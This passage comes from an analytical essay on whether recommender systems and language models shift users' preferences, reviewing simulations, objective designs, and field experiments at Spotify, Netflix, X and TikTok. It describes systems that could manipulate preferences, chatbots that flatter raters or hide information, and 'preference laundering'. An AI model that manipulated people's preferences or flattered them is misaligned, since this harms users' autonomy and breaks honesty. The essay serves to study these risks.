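| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

By the end, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender was recommending things users would not have liked at the start. The penalty raised its total from 6.33 to 16.05 and kept preferences closer to both reference points, but it cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The higher total is weaker evidence that users benefited than it looks, because the penalized system was trained to maximize that total.

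A real company can't observe preferences directly, and testing a manipulative recommender on people would be risky. So Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of users on 7,500 records of past selections and choices, and used it to simulate how people would respond to a new recommender. A penalized recommender trained entirely on these simulated responses scored 15.52 with the "real" users of the experiment, nearly as much as one trained on those users directly. The model was less accurate for the unpenalized recommender trained on its simulations, estimating a score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly. The method assumes that the company knows roughly how people's choices depend on their preferences, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded.

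### Natural change and welcome change

The penalty goes further than hiding an incentive. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. Carroll and colleagues also don't want a recommender to keep preferences fixed, so they added the natural shifts. Ideally, these would be how users' preferences would change if they could see and consider all the available content. A random recommender is a practical substitute, but an odd one, since few people would develop their tastes through a random feed.

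Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a related difficulty. One way to remove the incentive for tampering is to reward a recommender for the engagement that a fixed model of the user predicts, whatever the user actually clicks on. But if the user then becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own, the recommender will keep showing them very little of it. To fix this, the designer has to know how the user's preferences would have changed without the recommender.

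Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that even a perfect account of what caused a change in someone's preferences would not settle whether it was manipulation, because some people like the way a recommender changes them. They argue that the answer depends on the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that gave the author a taste for mushrooms would be making a welcome change, while one that kept the author away from mushrooms would leave the author with a dislike they don't want.

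People also care how their preferences change, and might welcome a new taste that came from study but not the same taste if someone else had engineered it. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender should ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. It could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes, so that they could correct it, for example by replying that they don't care for 1970s musicals.

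This test detects changes in what people want that measures of freedom miss. When the household assistant talks its resident out of walking, the resident has as many options as before. But if the resident enjoys the films and wishes they still wanted to walk, the assistant has changed them against their second-order preferences. Another resident might have asked for help learning to like quiet evenings, and the two could end up with identical, equally predictable routines.

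In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen argued that observers can't work out people's preferences from their actions alone, and *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies this criticism to recommenders. In the paper's example, an observer who sees somebody light a cigarette can't tell whether they are enjoying a reward or are ashamed of having bought another pack. The paper also cites an experiment on digital addiction in which 78% of participants set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks, without being paid to. Many people evidently have preferences about their own habits that a record of their clicks would not show, yet recommenders tend to give more weight to clicks than to what users say.

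### Reward functions that an agent can influence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask what a system should aim for if its actions can change the preferences it is meant to serve. In their model, a reward function R_θ scores outcomes according to a person's current state of mind, θ, and the system's actions affect the person's later state of mind. A person can therefore come to approve of an action that was bad by the standards they held before it changed them.

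Their main example is Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Bob dislikes the first video and scores it −100. Once converted, he scores each further video +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, then from the third step onwards, showing him the videos gives a higher total than not showing them. More generally, they prove that in a simple class of cases where a person can change only once and permanently, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them whenever this gives a higher long-run average reward than leaving them as they are.

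Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. A system that optimizes only for the next step has no incentive to convert Bob, but it will show clickbait because its objective leaves out the later loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and none of them works in every case:

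| Which preferences the system serves | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step | It converts Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | Early objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Those the person starts with | It prevents people from changing their minds |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It can still push people into changes they will regret |
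| Those at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Those at the present step, ignoring the future | It shows clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is |
| All those the person could come to have, each compared with doing nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

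The usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore score well by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted to be one. The natural-shift objective fails here too, because Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet without the assistant, so the objective still favours pushing him to write.

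The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It allows a system to influence someone only if every version of them that could result would consider the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing:

E[R_θ | the system acts] ≥ E[R_θ | the system does nothing], for every θ the person could reach

Each side is the total reward expected over the whole period. Teaching somebody to read might pass this test. Showing Bob conspiracy videos fails it because the original Bob objects. Trying to talk a convinced conspiracy theorist out of his beliefs also fails it.

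The mathematics can be the same for manipulation and education. Carroll and colleagues note that the numbers in Bob's case also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. For instance, the videos could be opera recordings that someone finds dull at first but later would hate to be without. The stories differ in how people regard the change, which the model expresses only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that the model's reward functions can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another, which is how the model would include second-order preferences.

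Adding second-order preferences would help, but Bob's case would remain hard. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy videos, even if he becomes a believer, while the converted Bob always wants to see them, even if he stops believing. His second-order preferences therefore conflict too, and the designer has to decide which Bob to ask. Ashton and Franklin's rule requires consent before the change, which protects the original Bob. It would also keep a Bob who started out as a conspiracy theorist from ever hearing a persuasive counterargument. Derek would knowingly agree to be pushed into poetry. His consent might show that the assistant hadn't manipulated him, but he would still be miserable.

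Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. This is a milder form of the problem with the resident with dementia who asks for a locked door and later asks to be let out. If Alice still wishes she didn't want fast food, her second-order preference supports refusing. If she has also changed her mind about her health, that preference supports placing the order, unless the assistant changed her mind. In one version of the story, the assistant has learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up content.

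### Preferences about preferences can change too

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around their test by first changing a user's second-order preferences. They think these are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, which might take a chronic illness to change. They say it is unknown how easily a recommender could change second-order preferences.

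An earlier paper by Ashton, Franklin and two others, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), objects to appealing instead to what people would want if they had full information, time to reflect and no pressure. It argues that these conditions are themselves preferences about how to form preferences, so the appeal assumes what it was meant to replace.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) raises a problem with asking people at all. It reviews research showing that people often construct preferences as they answer a question, and that their answers depend on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two carry the same information. The wording of a request for consent can affect answers in the same way, so a system that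 tested several wordings and kept the one that most people accepted would again be selecting for influence. The paper concludes that designers should regulate how a system affects the development of people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the result on reflection and whether the influence stays within bounds. This seems to describe the problem better than a fixed target does, but any bound on influence still needs a reference point, as the safe shifts did.

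A system may influence people more through conversation than through a list of recommendations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for language models that learn what each user values, but warns that this knowledge would also let a model work out which arguments and emotional appeals a particular person finds hardest to resist. It calls one danger "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards commercially or politically useful preferences and then appears to be serving their own wishes.

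Users can also resist changes to their preferences. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose so that their preferences don't drift too far. These people are acting on a second-order preference, but a recommender that learns only from clicks would record this as a lack of interest.

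## Evidence from deployed recommenders and language models

Simulated users follow the rules their programmers give them, so only studies of real people can show whether recommenders have made anyone more predictable. Suppose a viewer divides their evenings equally among four genres of film, which gives their choices an entropy of 2 bits. After a year with a recommender, they spend 70% of evenings on one genre and 10% on each of the others, and the entropy has fallen to 1.36 bits. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, because tastes settle. If the entropy for similar viewers without a recommender fell from 2 bits to 1.7 over the same year, the recommender accounts for 0.34 bits, about half of the 0.64-bit drop.

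*On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) estimates predictability from people's histories and finds that people who choose more obscure items tend to be harder to predict. This difference between users doesn't show how a recommender affected any of them. A good study of that effect would track how varied each person's behaviour is over time and compare it with that of people randomly assigned to do without the system.

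Even if people clearly became more predictable after using a recommender, the change could have several explanations. The company may have rewarded its system, perhaps unintentionally, for making people more predictable. The change may be a by-product of showing people whatever they seem likely to click on. Or people may have wanted a narrower range of content all along, and the recommender made it easier to find.

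### Listening and viewing

A two-week experiment on Spotify in 2019 comes closest to measuring whether recommenders make people more predictable. The experiment, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), covered 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. One group was shown podcasts popular with people of the same age, gender and country, and the other was shown podcasts personalized to each subscriber's taste in music. Personalization increased podcast streams by 29%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, personalization narrowed each person's listening, with 11.5% lower entropy in the categories they listened to, but it increased the variety across users by 6%.

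The average for individuals may have fallen without anyone's listening narrowing. Personalization attracted people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, and they streamed about 1.5 podcasts each. Most podcasts had only one category label, so someone who streamed a single podcast usually had an entropy of zero. Adding many such light listeners would lower the average. Holtz and colleagues warn that this result is not causal. They also describe two other field experiments, one in which personalization reduced individual variety and one in which its effect was neutral or positive.

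Netflix ran a much larger test in 2025, with 8.56 million subscribers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared subscribers whose recommender stayed frozen for 60 days with others whose recommender received every update. Those with the updated recommender played 0.62% more titles in total (counting each episode) and 1.2% more distinct titles. Their plays were also less concentrated on a few hits, by 1.2% on a standard index. Aridor and colleagues think that recommenders recommend hits when they have too little data about less popular titles, and that better algorithms need less data to match moderately popular titles with the right viewers.

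This is evidence against the idea that better prediction always narrows what people watch. Variety rose slightly even though Netflix tests each change individually and aims for engagement, a process that resembles the selection that led simulated learners to exploit their influence on users. However, both groups had a recommender, so the experiment can't show what having one does. Viewers can also watch more titles without watching more kinds of title. Netflix employed all six researchers. An earlier Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), used a model of viewers' choices to estimate that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase the overall diversity of viewing.

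Sixty days may be too short for a feedback loop to have its full effect. In an early simulation, published in 2018, Allison Chaney and colleagues found that users became more alike when recommenders were trained on behaviour that earlier recommendations had shaped. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a more recent simulation, found that individuals who relied more on recommendations could appear, at the end of a run, to have more varied consumption than those who relied less. But when reliance stayed constant, individual variety fell steadily as the loop continued. A study that looked only at the end might therefore report a gain in variety, while one that followed users without a comparison group would report a loss.

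Audits with automated accounts can show how a feed changes, but not how people change. Baumann, Arora and colleagues gave bots different interests and recorded the videos that TikTok offered them (*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, 2025). The feed amplified videos that matched each bot's interests and gradually became less diverse. People might have got bored with such a feed. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), TikTok users gave slightly higher ratings to sessions that differed from what they had watched before. AudResults also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and that feeds had become considerably more diverse in three years.

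### Political opinions

Russell's argument was about political extremism, which researchers have studied more than predictability. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 55th. The switch did not detectably change which party people identified with or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other).

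A shift like this doesn't by itself make people more predictable. If everyone moved 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction, opinions would be as varied as before. The result supports one premise of the argument, that a feed can influence what people think, but it doesn't show whether people became more predictable.

Some platforms might also keep people engaged without polarizing them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants saw either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as one that moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes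 a day, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce engagement.

Short exposure to a slanted video feed seems to have little effect on people's attitudes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, some participants got recommendations mostly from the same side as the last video, while others got an even mix. The recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, whereas a recommender that gradually changes people's preferences would have months to do so.

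### Reward, by-product or choice

The best evidence that people themselves choose a narrow range of content comes from an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, gave two million users a random selection of posts instead of a personalized feed, while six million kept the usual algorithm. Over a month, users with the random feed spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer posts attacking minorities. But they were 18% more likely to share such a post when they saw one, and some looked for posts that the random feed wasn't showing them. A survey found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes largely determined their behaviour.

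However, those users had already spent time with the algorithm, which might have helped form the tastes they kept. In the experiment on X, turning the algorithm on changed opinions, but turning it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear in the chronological feed afterwards. Among users who started with the chronological feed, the share following any conservative account was 8.0% for those who stayed on it and 11.7% for those who switched to the algorithm. Removing a recommender therefore doesn't return people to how they would have been without it. A better comparison group is people who haven't yet used one, such as Spotify's newcomers to podcasts.

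In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. They found that late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and that the effects lasted for weeks after the promotion ended. They suggest that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it got little evidence that its estimate was wrong. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then offered more celebrity content.

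The extra late-night viewing was a by-product, since the platform had intended the opposite. The case also shows that people can look more predictable than they are. Before the campaign, these users would have seemed to have a settled lack of interest in celebrity content, but the recommender had rarely shown them any. Measuring the entropy of clicks alone would not distinguish users with narrow interests from users who were shown a narrow range of content.

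None of these experiments shows a company's recommender steering people in order to make them predictable. To show this, researchers would have to compare the recommender with one trained in a world where recommendations couldn't change users, as Kasirzadeh and Evans propose. Researchers can do this in a simulation, but outsiders can't do it with a company's own system.

### Writing and ideas with AI help

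Studies of language models mostly measure whether people who use them produce similar work. A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated that AI help reduces the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The effect is large, but the estimate rests on only six comparisons with 1,017 participants in total. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), a well-known early experiment, found that writers who got story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike.

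People's own editing removes some of this similarity. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials, one in which 200 people were asked to write a short story and one in which 400 were asked to write a sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant. Most of those with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were very similar, with stories often starting with "I woke up". After participants revised the drafts, the texts were much more varied, but on most measures they were still more alike than texts written without AI.

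Jo and Raghavan also paid some participants for originality and others for technical quality. The originality bonus made AI-assisted pitches more varied. Stories also became more varied, but not by a statistically significant amount. Participants paid for originality kept consulting the assistant but copied less of its text. More experienced AI users relied more on its suggestions and produced more uniform work, so practice may not make people's work more varied.

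The effect also depends on how the assistant behaves. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), a language model that asked people questions made their ideas more diverse than before the conversation. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that online texts became more uniform in linguistic complexity after ChatGPT's launch. Other changes at the time may have contributed, but when language models polished human texts in the same study, the texts became more alike in style and kept most of their meaning.

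Whether the similarity lasts without AI is much less certain. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, had 61 students do creative tasks for a week. About half of them used ChatGPT on days two through six. Nobody used it on day one, on day seven or at a follow-up a month after the experiment. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the ChatGPT group began at 0.35 and the other group at 0.36. At the follow-up, they scored 0.39 and 0.33. The former ChatGPT users had mostly lost their advantage in creativity but still gave more similar answers. The study had only about 30 people per group and a single follow-up task, so the finding is not settled and is worth testing again with more people.

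Results from the same students show that similarity between people differs from the predictability of one person. One task was to list unusual uses for an everyday object. On the sixth day, students with ChatGPT came up with an average of 8.7 different kinds of use, compared with 5.6 for students working alone. On the seventh day, without ChatGPT, both groups were back to fewer than six. With ChatGPT, each student's list was more varied, but the lists resembled one another more. In the Spotify result, by contrast, each person's listening was less varied but people differed more.

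AI help could still make an individual writer easier to predict, for example if every story they wrote began with somebody waking up. Testing that would mean collecting many pieces from each person over months, some written with AI and some without, and measuring how much each new piece differed from that person's earlier ones.

### Whether language models act to reduce their own errors

A language model might make people's work more alike without having any incentive to do so. It is first trained to predict text that it can't change, just as a weather model is trained on old records, so this training doesn't reward it for influencing what people write.

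Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that this passivity may be temporary. They describe language models as unusual active inference agents that learn from text much as an animal learns from its senses. A model's outputs also affect the world, because people publish them, carry out plans they contain, feed them into other software, and pick up ideas from them. Some of these effects later appear in text on the internet. In 2023 the models lacked a fast way to learn from the consequences, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year and mostly did not feed back the results of the previous model's actions.

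Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap, because customers want models that adapt quickly and act independently. They predicted that the models would then learn to change the world to fit their own predictions, even if nobody intended to make them more like agents. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit said that an active inference system without built-in preferences would explore a little to find out where its inputs came from, but would basically try to make its environment more predictable.

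The argument moves too quickly from a closed loop to a drive to change the world. A model can learn from the consequences of its outputs without getting any credit for making those consequences easier to predict. The three ways in which Kulveit and colleagues expect the loop to close differ in this respect:

| How the loop closes | What the training rewards | Incentive to make text or people predictable |
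|---|---|---|
| A model's published text enters the next model's training data | Predicting the text that now exists | None from ordinary training, though text may still become more uniform |
| Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users | Imitating good replies, or earning users' approval | Only if predictable users approve more |
| A model learns continuously from users' responses | Depends on how developers score the responses | Direct, if the score for a reply includes how well the model predicts the response |

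Training language models on published text that includes earlier models' output is a form of retraining, in which each model fits data that its predecessors helped produce. Suppose 60% of human writers prefer one of two phrases, and a language model exaggerates this preference and uses the phrase 90% of the time. If the model writes a quarter of all new text, the phrase's share rises to 67.5%. The entropy of the choice falls from 0.97 bits to 0.91, which makes it easier for the next model to predict. If that model also exaggerates, the phrase spreads further. But training did not reward either model for spreading the phrase, and a model that used it 60% of the time would have left its share unchanged.

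The similar drafts in Jo and Raghavan's trials suggest that language models exaggerate in this way, and people who publish drafts without editing them would make published text more uniform. Developers could in theory select for this exaggeration by keeping whichever line of models made the fewest errors. But most developers train on much the same internet, so a model that made online text more uniform would help its rivals' successors as much as its own and gain little competitive advantage.

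Training on users' reactions creates a stronger incentive, but usually to please people, for instance by flattering them, which need not make them more predictable. If developers instead scored each reply by how well the model predicted the user's next message, ending every reply with "Shall I continue?" would be a good strategy. If users said yes 95% of the time, their answers would carry an average of only 0.29 bits of surprise, far less than most answers to an open question.

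Predictive Minds reports no experiments, but deployed recommenders provide a partial test because they already learn from responses to their own choices. After the bedtime campaign, letting the recommender learn this way led to more viewing, which engagement-based training would favour. The Netflix updates were followed by slightly more varied viewing. So far, this kind of learning seems to lead towards whatever the training rewards, which only sometimes includes predictability. The test is partial because recommenders choose from existing items, while a language model can write something new for each person.

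An AI agent that works on a task for days also observes the results of its actions, whether or not developers later train on them. Kulveit and colleagues count learning within a single session as a minimal version of the closed loop. A coding agent might reorganize a messy set of files, which would make its later observations more predictable. That wouldn't show that it wanted predictability, since tidy files also help it finish the job. A better test would give the agent a colleague who changes the files at unpredictable times without affecting the task, and a way to lock the colleague out.
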